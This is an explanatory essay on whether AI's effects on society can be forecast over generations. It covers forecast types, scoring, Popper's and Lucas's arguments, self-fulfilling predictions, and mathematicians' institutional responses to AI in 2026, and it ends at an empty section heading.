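# Can AI's effect on society be predicted over generations? Human responses, prior examples and the analogies to railroads, electricity and nuclear weapons

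## What does predicting AI's effect on society over generations involve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that otherwise requires human intelligence, such as writing software or reading a medical scan. Forecasts of its long-run effects range from a small addition to economic growth to human extinction. Many writers doubt that anyone can usefully forecast AI's effects on society decades ahead.

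Freethink's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future* is a popular statement of the view that nobody knows where AI leads and nobody ever knew anything about the future. Scholars hold more careful versions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who reject long-term predictions about technology, or give them little weight, "strong skeptics". "Weak" skeptics make such predictions but expect slower change. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden among the strong skeptics and place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to her, because he deliberately stopped his estimate of AI's economic effects at ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen calls his own version radical agnosticism.

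Whether AI's effect on society can be predicted depends on what people are trying to forecast, in what form, how far ahead, and how well a forecast must do to be useful. Here, a long-range forecast covers events ten or more years ahead, and "over generations" means roughly 25 to 100 years.

### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three things an AI forecast may predict. The first is capability, or when a system that can do a given thing first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is societal transformation, which begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national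 security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing these up. RAND defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gap can be large even within one survey. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Such dates have since moved earlier, but a 69-year difference between two descriptions of highly capable AI is hard to explain by technology alone. Some of it comes from the wording of the questions and from how long respondents think adoption takes.

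Of the three targets, capability is advancing fast and deployment is wide in late 2026, but the effect on whole economies is harder to detect. In April, the best AI model on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR could finish, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to about an hour and a half. A new Anthropic model raised the figure to just over three hours in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By December, AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people now use AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence of economic effects mixed, because some studies find fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations, but economists struggle to tell any aggregate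 effect from ordinary fluctuations.

A well-known forecast about radiology shows that AI's capabilities can be a poor guide to its effect on society. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction concerned capability, and whether it came true depends on how narrowly one reads it. The newsletter *Stop training radiologists* reports that AI now reads eye scans better than clinicians do. A physician writing in The New Republic eight years after the forecast found that deep learning still could not do what a radiologist does. Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis.

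The prescription also assumed that better machines would reduce the need for radiologists, which was wrong under any interpretation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster, which helped to raise demand for scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician makes the final read. Radiologists also spend much of their day on work other than reading scans, such as consulting with colleagues and monitoring patients. Even a forecaster in 2016 who knew exactly how well machines would read scans in 2026 would have needed to account for demand, insurance rules and radiologists' other work to predict employment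 correctly.

According to Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023), futurists of the 1950s anticipated the technology for video calls in some form, but social changes have proved harder to foresee. Experts on AI seem to be in a similar position today. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers and forecasters with proven records, and found that the respondents disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. Differences over how soon such AI would arrive mattered less.

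### Forecasts, conditional forecasts, projections and scenarios

People use "prediction" for several kinds of statement, and the failure of one kind need not count against another. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, all things considered. When the median respondent in each of Karger and colleagues' groups forecast annual US growth of 2.5%, they were allowing for slow AI, fast AI, recessions and everything else they thought possible.

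A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if some stated event occurs. The same survey described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist forecast that this would lead to economic growth of 3.5% a year and a labour force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) of 55% in 2050, against about 62% today. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If the scenario does not occur, nobody can check the growth and participation forecasts that depend on it.

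A forecaster can turn conditional forecasts into an overall forecast by multiplying each one by the probability of its condition and adding up the results. Economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of about 39%, 47% and 14%, and their median forecasts for the participation rate in 2050 were 59.2%, 57.0% and 55.0%. The weighted sum is about 57.6%, though this is only approximate because medians do not combine exactly. An error in the overall figure can therefore come from a wrong view of how AI develops or of how society responds to it.

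A projection extends a trend, and becomes a forecast only when somebody adds that the trend will hold. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption. An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and his levelled off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini note that internet use in the United States is now around 92% and still climbing. Modis had offered the number as notional, but the case shows how much the choice of curve can determine the result of a projection.

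A scenario, finally, is a detailed possible future that planners use to prepare, without claiming it is the most likely one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out five for world output. One follows Acemoglu's estimate of a modest boost. Another follows the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. A third follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone. At most one of the five can come true, but this is not a flaw, because scenarios should be judged by whether they are plausible and whether preparing for them does any good.

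### Probabilities and how to score them

Serious forecasters mostly give probabilities. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. That set is the reference class. To judge the forecasts afterwards, researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

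Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast which of ten new inventions will reach most homes within twenty years. In the past, 30% of comparable inventions did so, and three of these ten eventually do. Ana gives every invention the base rate of 30%. Ben and Chloe each pick four inventions to give an 80% chance and give the other six a 10% chance.

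| Forecaster | Probabilities | Inventions that succeeded | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | 3 of 10 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 80% for four, 10% for six | 3 of his four, 0 of his six | 0.082 |
| Chloe | 80% for four, 10% for six | 1 of her four, 2 of her six | 0.362 |

Ben's score is (3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.082, much better than the base rate's. Chloe sounded just as confident as Ben but scored worse than Ana. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which inventions will succeed. Ana's was perfect because she gave every invention a 30% chance and 30% succeeded, but her forecasts didn't distinguish one invention from another.

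Checking whether forecasters are well calibrated requires many events with known outcomes, and forecasts about AI's long run offer very few. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to something comparable with the rise of humans. Even if people can agree in 2040 on which level fits best, that single result will be little evidence of whether 35% was a good estimate. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may still be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

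### What "infeasible" can mean

Someone who says that predicting AI's long-run effects is infeasible may mean that it is impossible in principle, so that no method would succeed whatever the data. Evidence for this has to come from the nature of the system, such as proof that tiny differences grow without limit or that the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. A good forecasting record on the same kind of question would refute the claim, but a poor record can't establish it, because past forecasters may have used bad methods.

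David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, as quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that experience later reveals a technology's effects, but by then groups with an interest in the technology stand in the way of controlling it. Collingridge's claim is only about early prediction, so forecasts could still improve as the technology spreads.

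A more modest claim is that long-range forecasts do no better than a simple baseline, such as the base rate or the continuation of a trend. The record of past forecasts can test this claim, provided that somebody wrote the forecasts down, scored them and chose the baseline beforehand. The typical long-run baseline for US growth from government agencies and private forecasters is 1.7% a year, and an elaborate model of AI's effects would have to predict growth more accurately than that to be worth using. If it didn't, planners could still use the baseline, which may be enough for some purposes.

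Or the complaint may be that forecasts are too imprecise to guide action, even if they beat the baseline. Whether they are depends on the decision as much as on the forecast. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' range for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% at the 10th percentile and 61.0% at the 90th. The top of that range is close to today's rate, while the bottom is more than a quarter below it and would put a tax system built on wages in serious trouble. A treasury could not set a pension age on such a forecast, but it could reasonably ask how its revenues would hold up at 50% participation. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about defence planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

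### Why the horizon matters

Forecasts of AI's effect on society become less certain the further ahead they look, because more has time to change. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to estimate how many "digital minds" will exist in the coming decades, meaning AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence that make them candidates for moral concern. Writing in late 2025, he thinks current trends can be extended to 2030 "without too much doubt". Firms and governments have little time in five years to change their plans and carry out the new ones, and norms change slowly. After 2030 the forecast becomes "increasingly murky". Conditions in 2035 depend on what happens in 2030, and conditions in 2040 depend on those in 2035, with political decisions and world events affecting each step.

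Shiller admits that AGI might make even his five-year forecasts wrong. He still expects his estimates for 2030 to be reasonably reliable if AGI arrives in 2027, because nobody could deploy it everywhere at once and infrastructure would still be scarce. His reasons concern plans, supply chains and habits, so they support forecasts about deployment and society more than forecasts about capability, where METR's figure doubled between April and May 2026. For 2050 he estimates billions of digital minds, but his 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude.

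Such intervals widen because errors compound. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction over each five-year step, independent errors typically combine to a factor of about 4.7 after 25 years. If the errors all go in the same direction, as they might when the whole forecast rests on one mistaken assumption, the factor is 32. Small differences in growth also compound. An economy that grows at 3.5% a year is 4% larger after four years than one that grows at 2.5%. By 2050 the gap is about 25%, or $54.7 trillion against $43.7 trillion for the United States in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. After a century the faster economy is 2.6 times the size of the slower one.

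Most careful forecasts of AI's social effects stop well before the point where "over generations" begins. Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, and the expert panel's question about impact runs to 2040. Even Karger and colleagues, who asked about 2050, fell just short of that point, because 2050 was 24 years away when they published.

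## Why do human responses to AI make long-run forecasts unreliable?

Forecasters have good reason to stop after ten or twenty years, because AI affects society through how people respond to it. Legislators regulate a new capability, firms reorganise around it or ignore it, movements form for and against it, users pick up habits, and inventors build further technology on it. Most of the choices that will matter over the next 50 years have not been made yet, and many of the people who will make them have not been born. Each choice also changes the conditions for the next, as when a subsidy creates an industry that then lobbies to keep the subsidy. Hinton's advice about radiologists went wrong after a single round of such responses, and a forecast of society in 2075 has to get a long chain of them right, as well as the technology.

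Many human choices are easy to predict. Most drivers will stop at red lights tomorrow, and most firms will buy a tool that halves their costs if the law allows it. Human responses therefore make long-run forecasts unreliable only if some important responses are unpredictable in principle, or if small errors in predicting them add up to large errors about society.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

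The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known attempt to show that history is unpredictable in principle. He wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the view that social science should find laws of historical development and use them to predict where society is heading. Marxism was one of his main targets. In the preface he reduced his case to a short argument, which goes roughly as follows:

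1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise needs the most defence. Anyone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in 2060 would already have made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrates this with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction he has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and by then he has invented it. Popper also argued, more technically, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that the same limit applies to a whole society of predictors.

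The usual objection is that people can predict that a discovery will come, and sometimes roughly when, without knowing what it will contain. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his own forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months. Gasarch could forecast a proof without knowing how it would work, but two of his three dates were wrong, which would have mattered to anyone planning around them.

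Another objection is that knowledge influences some parts of history much more than others. No discovery can add to the number of people who will be 60 in 2076, because all of them are already alive. Popper accepted much of this. He thought his argument left room for economists to predict what would happen under stated conditions. His argument also does not rule out probabilistic forecasts, since a forecaster who gives mass unemployment by 2060 a 30% chance does not claim to know what anyone will invent before then.

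Popper's argument works best against detailed predictions of the course of history, which few AI forecasters make. AI makes his first premise more important, since AI systems now make discoveries themselves and may speed up the growth of knowledge on which the rest of his argument depends.

### The Lucas critique

Even without new discoveries, a pattern in past data can break down when people adapt to new rules. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique. At the time, governments forecast the effects of a policy with equations of roughly this form:

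yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy, xₜ is policy, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as how much people spend when their taxes fall. To forecast the effect of a new policy, economists changed xₜ and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If λ is the government's policy rule, θ is a function of it, θ(λ), so a new rule changes θ.

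Suppose that in past data each extra percentage point of inflation went with half a point less unemployment. A government raises inflation from 2% to 6%, hoping to cut unemployment by two points. Once workers and firms expect 6% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment drifts back towards its old level. The pattern held only while people did not expect the government to exploit it.

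*How Will We Judge?* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the same problem in academic hiring. Many papers now include a note on how the authors used AI, and a department could use these notes to judge a candidate's own contribution. The notes are informative partly because nobody's job has depended on them. Fortnow expects that once departments use them in hiring, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

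Any estimate of AI's effect on jobs that uses data from the 2020s is open to the same objection, because workers, schools and tax authorities will adapt. How much the objection matters is an empirical question. Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), reviewed the research that cited Lucas and found little evidence that the problem had made actual economic models unreliable. Lucas himself wanted economists to build models on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as preferences and available technology. That is reasonable advice for a tax reform, but over 50 years of AI, technology will certainly change and preferences may change too.

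### Innovations that nobody can list

A more radical claim is that forecasters can't even assign probabilities to future innovations. Before a coin toss, we know that the possible outcomes are heads and tails. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* argues that economies have no such list, because new products create unforeseen uses for old ones. The article compares this with evolution. Some early bony fish had lungs, which happened to affect how well they floated, and those lungs later evolved into the swim bladders that most fish now use to control their depth. Biologists can explain this afterwards, but it seems impossible to list in advance everything lungs might become. The article argues that without such a list, we can't assign meaningful probabilities.

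Forecasters can partly allow for inventions nobody has imagined by asking about outcomes with a known range. Whatever people invent, the US labour force participation rate in 2075 will be between 0% and 100%. Forecasters can also reserve some probability for "something else". Neither method helps much in choosing how wide the forecast should be, because there is no historical count of how often unimagined things happen. New inventions may also change which questions are worth asking. In 1926 a careful forecaster could have given a range for the number of telephone operators a century later, but would not have thought to ask about ransomware.

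### Jedlička's mechanisms

Popper, Lucas and the writers on innovation explain why responses are hard to predict, but say less about how those responses redirect a technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička describes several mechanisms and uses them to criticise scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario (2025), harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the scenario from Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

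Jedlička objects that all the feedback in these scenarios is reinforcing. Each harm makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts this. People in the scenarios do nothing as society moves towards disaster, although past periods of disruptive technology repeatedly produced organised resistance.

People respond to AI as they interpret it, which may differ from what it does. In a bank run, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Likewise, Jedlička thinks it matters less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whom the public blames for them. A forecaster who knew AI's true effect on employment in 2040 would still have to know what voters believed about it. (Forecasts themselves can shape such beliefs, which is the subject of the next section.)

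Beliefs can then lead people to mobilise. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023. He expects AI to threaten many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to mobilise against them, and imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He concedes that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their example shows that resistance is likely, but it is weaker evidence that resistance changes a technology's long-term outcome.

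Early choices can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. In 1846, an act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway track widths. For AI, Jedlička points to the choice between releasing models openly and keeping them closed, and to training data and rules that may influence later models. Forecasts are harder before such a choice and easier after it. A prediction in 1850 that most British trains would still use the same track width in 2026 would have been right.

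AI may develop differently under different political systems. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that a single global scenario, such as the "global and permanent" disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, will fit all of these systems.

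Finally, people may form bonds with AI systems or rebel against them. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Psychologists describe "reactance", the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. One person may love an AI carer that feels to another like constant supervision, and Jedlička thinks both reactions could influence politics. This is the most speculative of his mechanisms, since a few days with a robot at home is weak evidence about political movements decades later.

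Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that society would stay passive, but no probabilities. He acknowledges that he has not turned the mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues assume in their scenario that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution, which partly answers his argument. Both sides expect some people to object, but they disagree over whether objectors would still have enough power to change anything.

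### Ten turning points

Suppose a forecast depends on ten turning points, such as whether a major power bans some use of AI or whether unions win a say over it. A forecaster has an 80% chance of calling each one correctly, and the calls are independent. The probability that she gets all ten right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. With five turning points it would be 33%, and with twenty about 1%. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, she would need to be about 93% accurate on each.

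This is a strong reason to distrust any detailed story about AI's next 50 years, even one that sounds plausible at every step. But the forecaster knows more than the 11% suggests. Ten turning points with two outcomes each allow 1,024 different histories, so a random guess at the whole history would be right about 0.1% of the time. On average she gets eight of the ten right, and she has an 88% chance of getting at least seven. Seven may be enough to forecast whether average incomes will be higher in 2075, but it is no use if one wrong call changes everything after it.

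The assumption that the calls are independent also matters. If all ten depend on one belief, such as how fast AI will improve, they will tend to be right or wrong together. Her chance of getting all ten right could then be as high as 80%, but if she gets one wrong, she may get them all wrong.

### Whether responses cancel out or converge

Human responses can also make the future easier to predict, because they may offset one another. Falling enrolment in computer science should reduce the demand for professors. Yet *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that quite a few departments are advertising several posts, perhaps because universities are opening AI programmes. The evidence is anecdotal, and many poorer universities have cut or frozen hiring, but it shows how two effects of AI can offset each other.

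A simple model shows how much depends on the kind of feedback. Let dₜ be the distance between society and its expected path in year t, and let eₜ be a new shock each year with a typical size of 1:

dₜ = a × dₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The number a is the share of last year's deviation that carries over. People's responses reduce deviations if a is below 1 and enlarge them if it is above 1.

| Feedback | Typical deviation after 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
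|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting (a = 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| None (a = 1) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Reinforcing (a = 1.1) | 2.8 | 23.5 | 256 |

When negative feedback corrects deviations, a forecast for 50 years ahead is about as good as one for five. Jedlička's complaint about missing negative feedback could therefore support either more or less confidence in long-run forecasts. If resistance to AI reliably pulled society back towards a familiar state, the long run would be fairly predictable. It would be unpredictable if resistance sometimes corrected the course and sometimes, as in a revolution, set a new one. Jedlička expects something closer to the second case.

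Responses might also converge, because competition puts those who choose differently at a disadvantage. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military rivalry can push societies towards similar technologies whatever their members would prefer. A country that refuses a useful weapon may lose to one that adopts it. Competition gives forecasters a firmer basis than individual choices, but only while it lasts. Governments can agree to limit it, and forecasters would have to predict whether they will do so over AI.

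### How mathematicians responded in autumn 2026

Mathematicians are a good test case because AI changed their work quickly and they responded in public. In early September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven with a $1 million reward each. The economist Joshua Gans observed in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that what should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics had left mathematicians worried.

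About a week after the solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao, 2026) includes the text and explains that the signatories developed it within a week because they thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that companies were rushing to announce solutions without proper explanations or credit to earlier work.

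People mobilised for and against the declaration within days. It had over 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed and that the medallists' objections would not age well. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but thought that many good mathematicians care most about solving problems, and he feared a bitter split. Meanwhile, 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society drew a different lesson from the same progress. They wrote to the society's president to warn about the speed of AI development in general, as Ben Green reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the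 Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026).

None of this visibly slowed the companies. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other in late November.

Institutions changed their rules as well. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry about a flood of papers whose authors don't understand their own results. For 2027 they limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public and ended anonymous authorship, reversing a 2023 change. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

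In November, Fortnow shared a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

Researchers also debated who counts as an author. STOC requires all listed authors to be human. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, the philosopher Robert Pennock (2026) argues that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. He argues that scientists who use these systems are responsible for overseeing them, disclosing what the systems contributed and answering questions about the research.

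Some people had foreseen the conflict. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) predicted that changes to mathematics would be contested. It quoted the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh, who worried that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding. The medallists wrote something similar five months later. At a congress in July, Tao urged mathematicians to ask what their field is for, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Some mathematicians had already organised a response. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, grew out of a workshop in September 2025 and was public by June 2026 (Leiden University, 2026).

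The rule that only humans can be authors was probably the easiest to predict, since Nature and Science had both refused in early 2023 to list AI systems as authors. The other rules were harder to predict. In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* suggested that journals might eventually refuse papers until software had verified the proofs. That was a sensible guess if checking proofs was the bottleneck, but by the time STOC wrote its rules, the organisers were more worried about the number of papers and about authors who could not explain them. They therefore asked for recorded talks rather than machine-checked proofs. Nobody seems to have predicted the talks or the three-paper limit.

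Even so, STOC and the hiring group arrived at similar remedies. Both limit how much work people can submit and test whether they understand it. This is some evidence for convergence, although the two groups are in the same small field and could easily have influenced each other. A forecaster who knew that computer scientists already complained about hiring by paper count might have guessed the general approach, but not the details.

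Quantities were hard to forecast even a few months ahead. The STOC organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. They adopted the rules, but the STOC list still reached 1,665.

The rules may in turn change how authors behave. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) points out that authors once submitted early results and extended them before publication. Now that submissions are public, some may hold their papers back or use AI to finish the extensions sooner. The organisers call the rules experiments and intend to revise them for later conferences, so even an exact prediction of the 2027 rules would give only a rough idea of those for 2030.

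## What happens when people react to the forecast itself?

Forecasting society is hard partly because people can act on a forecast and change the outcome. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. Weather forecasts don't have it, because they don't change the weather. If economists predict that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2050, a government might pay firms to keep their staff, which would make the prediction less accurate. Firms might also stop training young workers for jobs they expect to disappear, which could make the prediction more accurate.

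### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The bank run that Jedlička mentions is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. It comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton imagined a false rumour ruining a sound bank within two days in 1932, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it.

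Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to learn from. After a rumour of insolvency makes a bank fail, the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination, where he saw the same pattern. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. Exclusion from unions and from many jobs left Black workers with few ways to earn a living except strikebreaking, which seemed to confirm the belief. Merton could tell that exclusion caused the strikebreaking because some unions had since admitted Black workers, and Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in those industries. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a published forecast about AI's effect on the whole world, because there is no second world without the forecast.

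A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s many experts warned that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years fixing the fault and few serious failures followed, so people still argue about whether the experts exaggerated or the warnings worked. A record of past forecasts may therefore count some successful warnings as errors, and some rumours as accurate because they caused the harm they predicted.

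### When a published forecast can be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid economic forecasts. He thought that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls showed that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still be right.

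Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for some event, and publication makes the true probability f(p). The published forecast is correct if

p = f(p)

At least one such p exists if f is continuous, meaning that the true probability never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

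Take a severe wave of job losses, which governments do more to prevent the likelier it seems:

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the probability of job losses is 80% without any warning, and people's response to a published forecast lowers it by 0.6 times the forecast, then publishing 80% cuts the probability to 32%. The only public forecast that would be correct is 50%, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. It may not be the best one to publish, because a forecast of 80% would prevent more job losses.

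Investors in a new technology may instead follow one another. Few invest if success looks unlikely and many if it looks likely, which gives an S-shaped curve such as

f(p) = 0.1 + 2.4p² − 1.6p³

This curve has three correct forecasts, at about 15%, 50% and 85%. A forecaster who publishes either 15% or 85% will be right and can expect a Brier score of 0.125, although the technology will probably fail in the first case and succeed in the second. Accuracy therefore does not determine which future occurs, which may depend on what investors believed to begin with or on which forecaster they trust.

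Suppose a parliament will ban an AI system if the official forecast of a serious accident reaches 50%. Below that level, the system stays in use and the true probability of an accident is 90%. At 50% or above, the ban reduces it to 10%. No published forecast can be correct, and the theorem does not apply because f jumps at 50%. Such jumps are common in politics because laws and votes often have thresholds. Even smooth behaviour by individuals may not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

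### Why the theorem gives little help over generations

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters can't use it to find that forecast unless they know f. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that knowing f includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If governments in the job-loss example respond only half as strongly, f(p) becomes 0.8 − 0.3p and the correct forecast rises from 50% to about 62%.

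For AI, forecasters may not know whether f rises or falls. A warning about an AI arms race could persuade governments to negotiate, or convince them that they must win. Researchers have far more evidence about elections, but *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that they still dispute whether a candidate's early lead tends to grow or shrink. The answer may differ between countries.

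The response also changes over time. People who have seen several alarming forecasts fail may ignore the next one, and a new government may react differently from the last.

People also see many competing forecasts. Suppose governments respond to the average of two forecasts of job losses, and one forecaster publishes 80%. The other would then have to publish 43% to be correct. Each forecaster would have to predict what the rest will publish, and published views on AI range from Acemoglu's forecast of a modest economic boost to Yudkowsky's forecast of human extinction.

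However, people's reactions to a forecast may matter less for some distant events than for near ones. Few people in 2075 will remember a forecast from 2026, and publishing a forecast does not change the outcome if nobody responds to it. But a forecast could have effects long after people have forgotten it if it influences an early choice that is hard to reverse, such as whether companies release powerful models openly.

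### What repeated retraining can and cannot achieve

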